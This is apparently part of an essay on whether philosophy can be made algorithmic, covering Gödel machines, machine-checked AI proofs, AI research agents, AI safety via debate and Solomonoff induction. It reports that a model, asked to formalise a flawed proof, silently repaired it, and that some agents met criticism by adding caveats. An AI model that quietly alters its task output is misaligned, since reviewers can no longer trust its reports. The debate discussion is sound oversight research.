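Universal search never changes, but Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and, alongside it, runs a version of universal search that looks for a proof that a particular rewrite would be useful. When it finds one, it makes the change. *Gödel Machines* claims that each change is globally optimal, because the proof must also show that the machine would do no better by continuing to look for alternatives.

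This resembles Dai's suggestion of using philosophy to work out philosophy itself. But the machine has to start with axioms that describe its hardware, its software and what its designer knows about the environment. It also needs a utility function, which the user can choose freely, as Schmidhuber explains in his short history of AI, *2006* (2007). The machine uses both to judge a rewrite. It could replace its utility function only after proving that the change would be useful according to the old one. Dai's imaginary maximiser could never discover that its universal prior was wrong, and a Gödel machine with a mistaken utility function has much the same problem.

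In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber argues that if a Gödel machine has no provably useful rewrite, "then humans will not find one either". That is right if he means that humans couldn't prove anything useful from the same axioms. But people have often changed their methods without a proof. The mathematicians who first used expected value to analyse gambling could not have proved that it was the right thing to calculate, but it gave sensible answers, and later mathematicians improved on it. A Gödel machine would have waited for a proof, which would protect it from many bad ideas but might also have kept it from developing probability theory.

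### Guessing instead of enumerating

Recent AI systems often keep the checker and replace the enumeration with a language model that proposes likely candidates. Schmidhuber's version of universal search can already use such a model, because the designer chooses its initial probability distribution over programs. In Levin's scheme, a particular 100-bit program gets at most a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ share of the time. A model that writes that program once in a million attempts shortens the search by a factor of about 10²⁴.

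AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables of numbers) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Anyone can check the new method by writing out the algebra, but that doesn't show that 48 is the minimum or that saving one multiplication was worth the effort.

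AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). People had first translated the problems into Lean. The computer could confirm that AlphaProof had proved the translated statements, but people had to judge whether those statements matched the original problems. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language, and former medallists marked its answers.

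Expert marking is harder to arrange for research problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". By August, the company was attaching Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten results from an early version of its Astra model and put the computing cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. According to Quartz (2026), the Lean files contained no uses of "sorry", the command that stands in for a step not yet proved.

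### Navier–Stokes

The most famous of these results concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements, labelled A to D. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C, and also of D. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found it 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

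OpenAI's researchers didn't know which of the statements was true, so they gave different ones to different groups of agents. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers judged that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the famous problems and moved agents to it from the others. This was a judgement about the value of computation in Russell and Wefald's sense, though the researchers apparently made it without using the formula.

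Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result. But OpenAI had also published a proof in ordinary prose, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean proof doesn't match it. The written proof includes a claim that four extra derivatives are enough to control a certain function, but the closest result in Lean needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

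A smaller example in their paper makes it easier to see how this can happen. They asked Astra to translate into Lean a proof that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

The statement is true because the left side equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The supplied proof was wrong because it factorised the left side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Astra returned a Lean proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. A model that has to produce something Lean accepts will do better by repairing a faulty argument than by translating it faithfully.

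Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct but does not guarantee that OpenAI's written proof is, though they don't claim the written proof is wrong. By early November, Hansen still thought that the code reflected a real solution, and OpenAI said that its models might have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Readers can probably rely on Lean to know whether the theorem is true, but those who want to understand why will read the written proof, which no machine has checked so far.

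### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, along with Lean versions of many of the proofs, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of heavy computing each.

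About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean would reject a formal proof that depended on a wrong sign, although a model might correct the sign without flagging the change when translating the proof into Lean.

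Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the results that lack a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, apparently thousands of them.

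The failures matter only if the checker is imperfect, because more of them will then get past it as their number grows. To take invented figures, suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. A reviewer who catches 98% of the wrong proofs will still pass 74 of them, so about a fifth of the proofs he accepts will be wrong. If the model had attempted only 400 problems and solved the same 300, he would pass two wrong proofs.

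Human checking is slow, and the manuscripts can be hard to follow. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician's colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. When the same mathematician tried using ChatGPT as a checker, its output described one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". Neither that assessment nor a model's assessment that its own proof is correct is worth much unless an expert confirms it.

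Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has started choosing its own questions, but the Lean files don't show whether it chooses good ones.

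In late October, OpenAI claimed to have a proof for another of the Clay Institute's problems, on whether Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists already use, has a sound mathematical basis. In early November, outsiders still could not check the 1,147-page proof because the company was withholding it while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said that its members "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times.

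### A checker leaves little to be confused about

These impressive results are weak evidence that machines can do what the proposal describes. If someone has a reliable checker and some answer would pass it, she can find one by universal search, so she isn't confused in the proposal's sense. In 2025, a machine could have started listing every possible Lean proof in order of length and testing each one. If the Lean proof of statement C is sound, the machine would have found a proof after an absurdly long time. So mathematicians working on the problem were short of computing time, like somebody trying to factorise a 1,000-digit number, rather than confused in this sense.

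A mathematician can't use a method that would take longer than the universe will last, and finding a quicker one takes new ideas. This work is hard, and the skills it requires may also help with philosophy. But she knows what a proof would have to look like, so she can eventually find out whether an idea was any good. The proposal also has to account for people who seem to make progress without such a test.

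Mathematics does contain questions of that kind. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms, so a machine searching for a proof or disproof from them would run forever. Mathematicians can adopt a new axiom that settles the question, but they need a reason to accept it, and checking proofs in Lean won't provide one, because Lean accepts whichever axioms they give it.

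We can therefore make the proposal precise where somebody has defined success, which is where we least need philosophy. Defining success may already have taken some philosophical work. In OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force drives it to break down. This doesn't tell us whether a moving fluid could break down without an outside force, which some people may find more interesting. Statement C of the official formulation allows the force, so the proof counts as a solution. To build a checker for the insect question, somebody would have to decide in advance, just as precisely, what would count as showing that an ant matters.

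## Proposing and judging ideas when nothing settles the answer

People who argue about ants have never had a way to check the answer, yet they drop some arguments, keep others and sometimes change their minds. Dai's three-part model is an attempt to describe what they are doing. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* covers the model in only a few lines and leaves most of the details open.

### The model as an algorithm

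Let *h* be the reasoner's hidden state, which includes her habits, her hunches and her sense of what a good argument looks like. Let *R* be the record of every idea and argument so far. She starts with a question and repeats three steps:

1. Propose: think of a new idea, with *h* and *R* determining which ideas are likely to occur to her, and add it to *R*.
2. Evaluate: score the ideas in *R* by standards that depend on *h*.
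3. Update: replace *h* with a new state that depends on the old one and on *R*.

After any round, her output is whatever answer the best-scoring ideas support. No step tells her to stop.

Suppose she proposes that anything that avoids damage can feel pain. Ants avoid damage, so they feel pain and therefore matter. She gives this argument a high score. In the next round she thinks of a robot lawnmower that backs away from a pond. By the same argument the lawnmower feels pain, which seems absurd to her, so she lowers the score. From then on, whenever she meets an argument from behaviour, she asks whether a simple machine could behave the same way. She marks down an argument about crabs that she used to like, and her next ideas are about nervous systems.

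A friend who follows the same exchange might decide that we have been too quick to dismiss lawnmowers. Both people have encountered the same argument and counterexample, but they will find different things plausible next week.

In Dai's model the standards change along with the opinions, whereas a Bayesian always revises her opinions by the same rule. The rule for updating *h* could still be fixed, in which case there would be a method after all, but nobody knows what it is. The model is also very general, since a novelist revising a draft goes through the same steps. It describes how someone might work without a checker but doesn't explain why the work should lead to the truth.

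### Can machine learning copy the three parts?

A programmer might try building only the evaluation step. She could train a model to score arguments as philosophers do, then use a standard optimisation program to search for the highest-scoring arguments. Dai thinks there is some chance this would work well, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it without understanding metaphilosophy better.

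One reason for doubt is that, as in universal search, a program that tries enough arguments will find some that an imperfect checker wrongly gives top marks. A philosopher's judgement is also flawed, but she can think of far fewer arguments, so she seldom meets a fallacy convincing enough to fool everybody.

So the programmer would want to copy the other steps too, and Dai thinks these are "very hard or impossible for ML to capture". There is too little training data on how people come up with ideas, and the hidden state can't be observed.

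The claim about training data looks much weaker than it did in 2019. Language models have since learned from an enormous amount of text and can produce arguments about insects indefinitely. But Dai may still be right about the rarest and most valuable ideas. Hardly any text records someone arriving at the idea of expected value for the first time, though thousands of textbooks explain it.

The claim about the hidden state is also too strong. Statisticians often use observable effects to estimate things they can't observe, and a model that predicts a philosopher's next paragraph well may have to represent something like her state of mind. But published philosophy leaves out most of the relevant effects, because philosophers usually remove their false starts and changes of mind before a paper appears. Models that reason at length do write out their false starts, but they learned to do so largely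 on problems with checkable answers.

### Two research projects without an answer key

A recent experiment with AI agents provides some evidence about all three steps, although its subject was machine learning rather than philosophy. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect distributional shift in models that work with tables of data.

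Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, web access, rented processors for experiments, and $3,000 to spend on using the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches. They then graded the agents' papers as conference referees would.

The agents did almost all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results, and the researchers had to fix only one software bug. Nine of the 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

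Both sets of authors found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first attempts, but the later ones were worse. David Africa, one of the graders, noticed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

Each agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, which caught many of the flaws that the human graders later found, such as hand-picked test cases. But the reviewers listed fatal flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the reviewer may reject everything.

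The agents were worst at changing how they worked. They usually responded to a damning review by adding caveats. One had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five hours. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, based on small experiments, and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. It still had more than 100 hours left. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the inference "a huge leap". Both agents finished with over half their money for model use unspent.

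This resembles Dai's model without the update step, but his explanation for why that step would be missing may be wrong here. The agents' software condensed their earlier work to save space, and they lost track of instructions over the six days. A bug wiped one agent's working context 14 times and the other's five times. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure instead. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become stuck on an early conclusion.

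Another run, on the question about tables, used GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's agent software. It had many of the same faults, but the agent managed its budget in nearly the opposite way. It spent most of its $3,000 trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one, and the money ran out in just over two days.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail. The colleagues surveyed beforehand gave a paper a median 30% chance of earning at least a weak acceptance. If that was right for each paper, and the results were independent, both would fail 49% of the time. Even an agent that succeeded three times in four would have a 1 in 16 chance of failing twice. The original authors also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon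 improve itself into runaway superintelligence.

The logs are more informative than the scores. In more than one run, the researchers saw an agent receive accurate criticism and leave its approach unchanged. Two cases can't rule out that better models or software would fix this, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

The agents could at least see from experiments when an idea wasn't working. A philosopher usually has only other people's objections, so an agent that adds caveats when its experiments fail would probably also add them when people object to its paper on ants.

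### How many rounds does an argument need?

Dai contrasts how arguments end in philosophy and mathematics. A mathematician settles a dispute with a proof, perhaps after another round or two of finding and repairing flaws. In philosophy, counterarguments are followed by counter-counterarguments, and there may be "no fixed number of rounds" that is enough to settle every problem. He borrows the comparison from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

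P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a completed grid for a huge sudoku is easy to check, even though it may be hard to tell whether the sudoku has a solution. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* lines is similar, as long as the checking time may grow with *n*. This is why Dai compares mathematics to NP, though the comparison is rough because the shortest proof of a theorem can be far too long to write down.

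PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Checking every possible game might take an impractically long time, but the computer needs to store only one game at a time. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is larger, though nobody has proved it.

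*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses these classes to analyse a way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and only that debater wins.

To get a theorem, the researchers replaced the human with a polynomial-time program *H* and assumed that Alice and Bob play perfectly. With two statements, Alice wins on question *q* if

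there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

where *x* is her statement, *y* is Bob's reply, and 1 is a verdict in her favour. Longer debates can settle harder problems.

| Statements in the debate | When Alice wins | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge agrees with her unaided | P |
| One | She has a statement that convinces the judge | NP |
| Two | She has a statement that survives every reply | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
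| A fixed number *n* | She can answer every line of attack within *n* statements | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | She can answer every line of attack, however long the debate needs to be | PSPACE |

Their example of counting primes shows how a judge can settle a question that she could not answer alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She also has to state how many of them are no greater than 50. If she gives the right number, 15, she is committed to 11 between 51 and 100, where there are only 10. Bob disputes the count for that half, and Alice has to split it again, with her extra prime in one of the parts. After at most seven splits they disagree about a single number, perhaps 91. The judge divides it by 7, gets 13, and rules against Alice. Counting up to a billion would take only about 30 splits, because the number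 of rounds grows very slowly with the size of the range.

The general theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which perfect debate gives the right answers. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with real debates only an analogy. They also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued about which digit an image showed, by revealing pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest. The judge was 59.4% accurate when it saw six random pixels. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the six, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to a wrong digit in advance.

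This doesn't carry over easily to philosophy. In the theorem, we start with a problem that has right answers and choose a judge to suit it, but philosophers start with themselves as the judges and don't know which problem their verdicts solve. Perfect debate about ants with one person as judge would show what she can be brought to accept and defend against every objection. If she and her friend react differently to the lawnmower, perfect debate may give each of them a different answer, and the theorem doesn't determine whose answer is right.

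Debate also discourages debaters from switching to a better answer. A debater who does so halfway through is supposed to lose, because the method depends on following one line of argument to its end. This makes sense for perfect players, who would have given the best answer at the start, but philosophers often learn what they should have claimed only by losing an argument.

Irving and colleagues anticipated much of this, warning that their result may not hold where reasoning is informal or where people can't formalise their own criteria for judging. They also suggested asking the judge for her opinion after every statement. If she is still changing sides at the end, the debate has failed. Many philosophical debates fail this test, though a failed debate can still end in the right answer. A debater could instead argue that the question is too hard to settle in the time available, and her opponent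 could try to refute her by settling it. But Irving and colleagues warned that debate would be useless if the winning strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything.

Theorists have continued to refine the idea. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for example, cites a 2025 paper on how to keep debaters from winning by obfuscation.

### Is philosophy slow because its problems are hard?

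Besides comparing philosophy with long debates, Dai argues that if philosophy can solve every problem in a very large class, it must have a "high computational complexity class", at least as high as that of any problem in the class. This would explain why philosophical discussions never seem to end.

Strictly speaking, the insect question can't have a complexity class. Complexity theorists measure how the work grows as a problem gets bigger, so they need an infinite family of problems and a right answer to each. A single yes-or-no question is always easy by their standards, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" solves it immediately. We could make a family by asking whether each possible creature deserves moral concern, with a description of the creature as the input. But we would still need to define the right answers, which is much of what we need philosophy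 for.

Dai allows for looser measures, such as how long a particular group of people would take to solve a problem, or how many rounds of debate they would need. These do apply to single questions. But by these measures, "philosophy has high complexity" means roughly that philosophy takes a long time, which is what he wanted to explain.

The argument also confuses the slowness of the method with the difficulty of the questions. A method that can solve anything must be able to work for a long time on hard problems, but it may also be slow on easy ones. Universal search is fully general, and it would take an absurdly long time to find a simple program of a few hundred bits. Philosophers might therefore be spending centuries on questions that would take an afternoon with the right method. Dai would probably welcome this possibility, since it is his reason for looking for faster methods, but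 it makes the time people have spent on a question poor evidence of its difficulty.

Philosophy might be slow for many other reasons. Philosophers get little feedback from the world and can mean different things by the same words without noticing. They also advance their careers more reliably by finding new objections than by agreeing with somebody. And if questions leave philosophy once people settle them, as the commenter quoted earlier suggested, the ones that remain will always look endless.

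We can test Dai's explanation by looking at small cases. Problems that are hard because of their size have small versions that are easy. Nobody can play Go perfectly on a full board, but a child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Philosophers have often reduced ethics to small cases, such as a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, and they still disagree about what to do. Dai could reply that the trolley problem only looks small, because the answer depends on most of ethics. That may be true, but he would then have to say how to measure the size of a philosophical question before anyone could test his claim.

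### Answers that may still change

A computer can eventually solve any problem in PSPACE, though it may take a very long time. Dai's last comparison is between philosophy and a machine that may never finish running but can still produce the right answer.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for all programs. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts.

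A simple procedure nevertheless always ends up with the right answer. The machine writes "does not halt" and starts simulating the program. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "halts". For a program that stops after five million steps, the answer is wrong until then and right from then on. For a program that never stops, the answer is right from the beginning.

An observer who sees "halts" knows the answer is final. If she sees "does not halt", the machine may already be right, or it may later change its answer. She can sometimes tell which, for example by noticing that the program just repeats one instruction, but Turing's proof implies that no method works for every program.

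This is a limit computation, which may revise its output finitely many times and never indicates that it has finished. *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (Putnam, 1965) described such procedures and showed that they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer could solve if it could also look up the answer to any instance of the halting problem.

Putnam also considered procedures with a known limit on how many times they change their answer. The machine above changes its answer at most once, so an answer of "halts" is final. If philosophers knew that they would change their minds about insects at most four times, they could stop after the fourth, but nobody has suggested where such a limit might come from.

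Schmidhuber's General Turing Machine, described in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, has the same freedom. It can edit symbols it has already printed, which the machine he compares it with can never do. Its output converges if each symbol changes only finitely many times. Dai thinks philosophy looks a lot like this, because people keep changing their minds as new arguments arrive and never know when they have reached the correct answer.

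The comparison supports his worry about the hidden state. Suppose a programmer trains a model on the halting machine's output for programs that are still running after an hour. That output is always "does not halt", so the model will learn to give that answer and never revise it. It will fit the training data perfectly and be wrong about every program that stops later. A model trained on today's philosophers could similarly copy their present opinions and miss whatever would eventually have changed them.

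Dai advises someone who depends on such a machine to work out how it operates and make copies, or failing that to put "layers and layers of protection around it". For philosophy, he thinks this leads to ideas such as halting technological progress, or having AI systems take their goals from simulated people who live and argue somewhere safe. Putnam's procedures suggest a less drastic policy: always act on the latest answer, and you will make only finitely many mistakes. That is good enough for a mathematician working on paper, but a civilisation could do permanent damage by acting on an answer about insects just before it changes for the last time.

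### Does philosophy converge?

The halting machine shows that a process can be reliable in the long run without ever giving its users certainty, and that changing an answer isn't a sign of failure. But we trust the machine because we can prove that it ends up right. If the program stops, a faithful simulation will reach that point. Dai has no such proof for philosophy, and three things could go wrong.

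Philosophers' opinions might never settle, like the output of a machine that alternates between "yes" and "no" forever. They might also settle on a wrong answer, just as a machine that always writes "does not halt" converges instantly but is wrong about every program that halts. Or there might be no right answer, as some critics of the proposal believe.

The first possibility is hard to rule out in general. Schmidhuber proved that no General Turing Machine can determine whether an arbitrary program for such machines will converge, even if it can revise its answer any number of times before settling. Somebody may still be able to prove that a particular program converges, just as we can prove that some programs never halt. To do this for philosophy, they would need to know what the program is.

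*David Chalmers argument junkie*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, reports Chalmers's thesis that philosophy has not achieved "large collective convergence to the truth" on its big questions. Neither this record nor any other finite one could refute Dai's comparison of philosophy to a limit computation, because such a computation can change its answer any finite number of times before it settles. But the comparison therefore doesn't explain why we have seen two thousand years of disagreement rather than growing agreement, since both are compatible with eventual convergence.

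Dellsen, Lawler and Norton, in *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress*, distinguish making progress from being able to tell that we have made it. For example, the halting machine can have the right answer for years while its owner still wonders whether it is right. Philosophy also has no single output. A thousand philosophers might each settle on an answer, some correctly, without ever agreeing. To treat philosophy as one machine, we have to decide whose opinion counts as its output.

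However, we don't have to take convergence on faith. In *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, Kelly and Glymour used formal learning theory, the mathematical study of when a learner can reach the truth, to work out when scientific inquiry would eventually answer a clear question. Some questions are easy to answer eventually. To find out whether an endless sequence of 0s and 1s contains a 1, a learner can answer "no" until she sees a 1 and then switch to "yes".

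No method works for some other questions. Suppose she has to decide whether the sequence contains infinitely many 1s. An opponent can show her 0s until she answers "no", which she must do eventually because the 0s might continue forever. He then shows her 1s until she answers "yes", and goes back to 0s. He can keep her changing her answer forever, whatever method she uses.

To classify the question about ants, someone would first have to specify what evidence a reasoner might receive over unlimited time, and which answer would be correct for each possible sequence of evidence.

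## Four philosophical questions as tests of the proposal

Nobody has specified any of this for ants. But philosophers have worked on some other questions long enough that we can see what puzzled them, what they tried, how they judged their attempts and what they ended up with. Four of these are what counts as a procedure, how to learn from experience, what knowledge is, and whether we have free will.

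### What is a procedure?

In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would determine whether any given statement in a standard logical language is provable. Someone who found one could show how it worked, but proving that none existed meant proving something about every possible procedure, and nobody had precisely defined "procedure." Mathematicians called a function "effectively calculable" if a person could work out its values by following rules, without ingenuity, and they agreed on many examples, such as long division.

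Alonzo Church proposed one based on the lambda calculus, his notation for functions, but Kurt Gödel was not convinced. Alan Turing's 1936 paper started instead from a person with a pencil. Turing argued that she can tell only finitely many symbols apart and can take in only a few squares of paper at a glance. She also has only finitely many states of mind. Her next step depends on her state of mind and the symbols in front of her, so a machine with a finite table of instructions can do whatever she does. For example, this table adds one to a binary number, starting from its last digit:

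| Digit in the current square | Write | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Move one square left and use the table again |
| 0, or nothing | 1 | Stop |

It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

With this definition, Turing proved that Hilbert and Ackermann's procedure does not exist. He showed how to write, for any machine, a logical statement that is provable only if the machine eventually prints a certain symbol. A procedure for logic would therefore predict whether any given machine ever prints that symbol, and Turing had already proved that no machine can do that. Church had reached the same result slightly earlier using his own definition.

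Turing argued for his definition in three ways. He appealed to intuitions about the person with the pencil, proved that his definition covers the same functions as Church's, and showed that machines could compute many familiar numbers. A computer could check the proof, but the proof shows only that two formal definitions agree, and both could be wrong. No computation can compare a formal definition with an informal idea, because nobody can give a computer the informal idea as input. Turing admitted that all arguments of this sort are "bound to be, fundamentally, appeals to intuition". Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich have since derived the correctness of Turing's definition from axioms about algorithms, but we still need a reason to accept the axioms.

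This example supports the proposal best. People had no accepted method for answering "can any procedure do this?" until they found a definition that made it a mathematical question, and mathematicians have since answered it for many problems. In 1970, for example, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

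It is also an unusually easy case. Mathematicians already agreed about which methods were procedures, so their shared intuitions worked almost as well as a checker. People's intuitions about ants vary much more. The proposal also relies on the idea of a procedure, so it would be odd if it fitted this case badly.

### How should we learn from experience?

David Hume asked in the eighteenth century why we should expect bread to nourish us tomorrow just because it did yesterday. We can't answer that such expectations have worked so far, because that assumes what Hume wanted us to justify. A more practical problem is that any record fits endless patterns, so even someone who trusts experience has to decide which pattern to expect.

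Rudolf Carnap tried to solve the practical problem with a formula. For a coin that has landed heads *s* times in *n* flips, his rule gives the next flip a chance of heads of

(*s* + λ/2) / (*n* + λ),

where λ sets how slowly to learn. After ten heads in ten flips, the chance is 92% if λ is 2 and 67% if λ is 20. Carnap found no agreed way to choose λ. His rule also takes no account of order, so after 0101010101 it gives 0 and 1 equal chances.

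Ray Solomonoff, who had studied with Carnap, published a much more general rule in 1964. It gives a sequence *x* the weight

*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−*l*(*p*)) over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*,

where *l*(*p*) is the program's length in bits, counting only the part needed to print *x*. The chance that the next digit is 1 is then *M*(*x*1) / *M*(*x*). Suppose only two programs print 0101010101. A 20-bit one goes on alternating, so its next digit is 0, and a 35-bit one prints nothing but 1s from then on. The shorter program gets 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times the weight, so the rule is 99.997% sure that the alternation will continue.

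Solomonoff's rule learns quickly if the digits come from a short program. Suppose that program is 100 bits long. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, because the true program always fits the record. Each time the rule gives the correct next digit a chance of a half or less, the weight at least halves. This halving can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is.

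Nobody can carry the rule out, because some programs run forever without printing another digit and, by Turing's result, no procedure can identify them all. A computer can keep running programs and improving its estimate of *M*(*x*), but it can never determine how close the estimate is, so the rule is at best a limit computation.

The answer also depends on the reference machine, the programming language we use to measure the programs' lengths. In another language, the alternating program might take 35 bits and its rival 20, and the rule would assign a probability of 99.997% to the opposite answer. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, so the choice matters less as data accumulates, but after only ten digits it can matter more than anything else. We could insist on a simple language, but we would need another language to measure its simplicity,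 so we still face a form of Carnap's problem of choosing λ.

The rule doesn't answer Hume either. The limit of 100 mistakes holds only if a 100-bit program produces the digits, and we would have to learn from experience whether the world is like that.

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai recalls that when he was about 20, Bayesian probability and the universal prior (Solomonoff's weights) seemed to him an elegant solution to the philosophy of science. Then he ran into puzzles about copying and forgetting. For example, someone about to step into a duplicating machine could know every physical fact about what will happen and still not know what probability to give to waking up as the copy.

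The search produced an exact rule, a proof of how well the rule learns, and some narrower questions with no accepted method. That is progress, but it has not yet given programmers anything they can run.

### What is knowledge?

Many philosophers used to think that knowing something means having a justified true belief. Edmund Gettier gave two counterexamples in a 1963 paper. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief was justified and true, but it seems wrong to say that he knew.

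Philosophers certainly worked harder on defining knowledge after Gettier, but a commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* exaggerated in writing that the old definition had "solved" knowledge for 2,300 years. Socrates considers and rejects a similar definition in Plato's *Theaetetus*.

Smith's belief rested on something false, so one repair was to require that the belief not do so. Alvin Goldman then described a driver who sees a real barn and believes that it is one, not realising that all the other "barns" in the district are painted fronts. The driver's belief rests on nothing false, but many philosophers say he was too lucky to know. Robert Nozick suggested that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Saul Kripke replied by supposing that the real barn is red and that nobody could have built a red fake. By Nozick's condition, the driver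 then knows that he sees a red barn but doesn't know that he sees a barn.

This looks a lot like a search with a checker. Philosophers propose a definition and reject it if it disagrees with their verdict on some case. However, a definition that survives every known case hasn't passed, because somebody may still find a counterexample. Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, observes that philosophers are especially good at agreeing on negative claims such as Gettier's. But agreement is limited even on Gettier's claim. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about a quarter accepted or leaned towards the justified-true-belief definition, about a third preferred some other analysis, and nearly as many thought that no analysis exists.

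When people ask what knowledge is, it is not obvious what procedure they are missing, because most of us can tell whether Smith knew who would get the job without having a definition. *Dissolving philosophy*, a LessWrong post, suggests that such questions are about how we make these judgements. When Socrates asks what justice is, he means roughly "which algorithm does our brain use when we judge something just?" If somebody proposes that justice is paying debts, Socrates asks whether to return a sword to a friend who now wants to murder people. He rejects the proposed algorithm because it gives the wrong output in this case.

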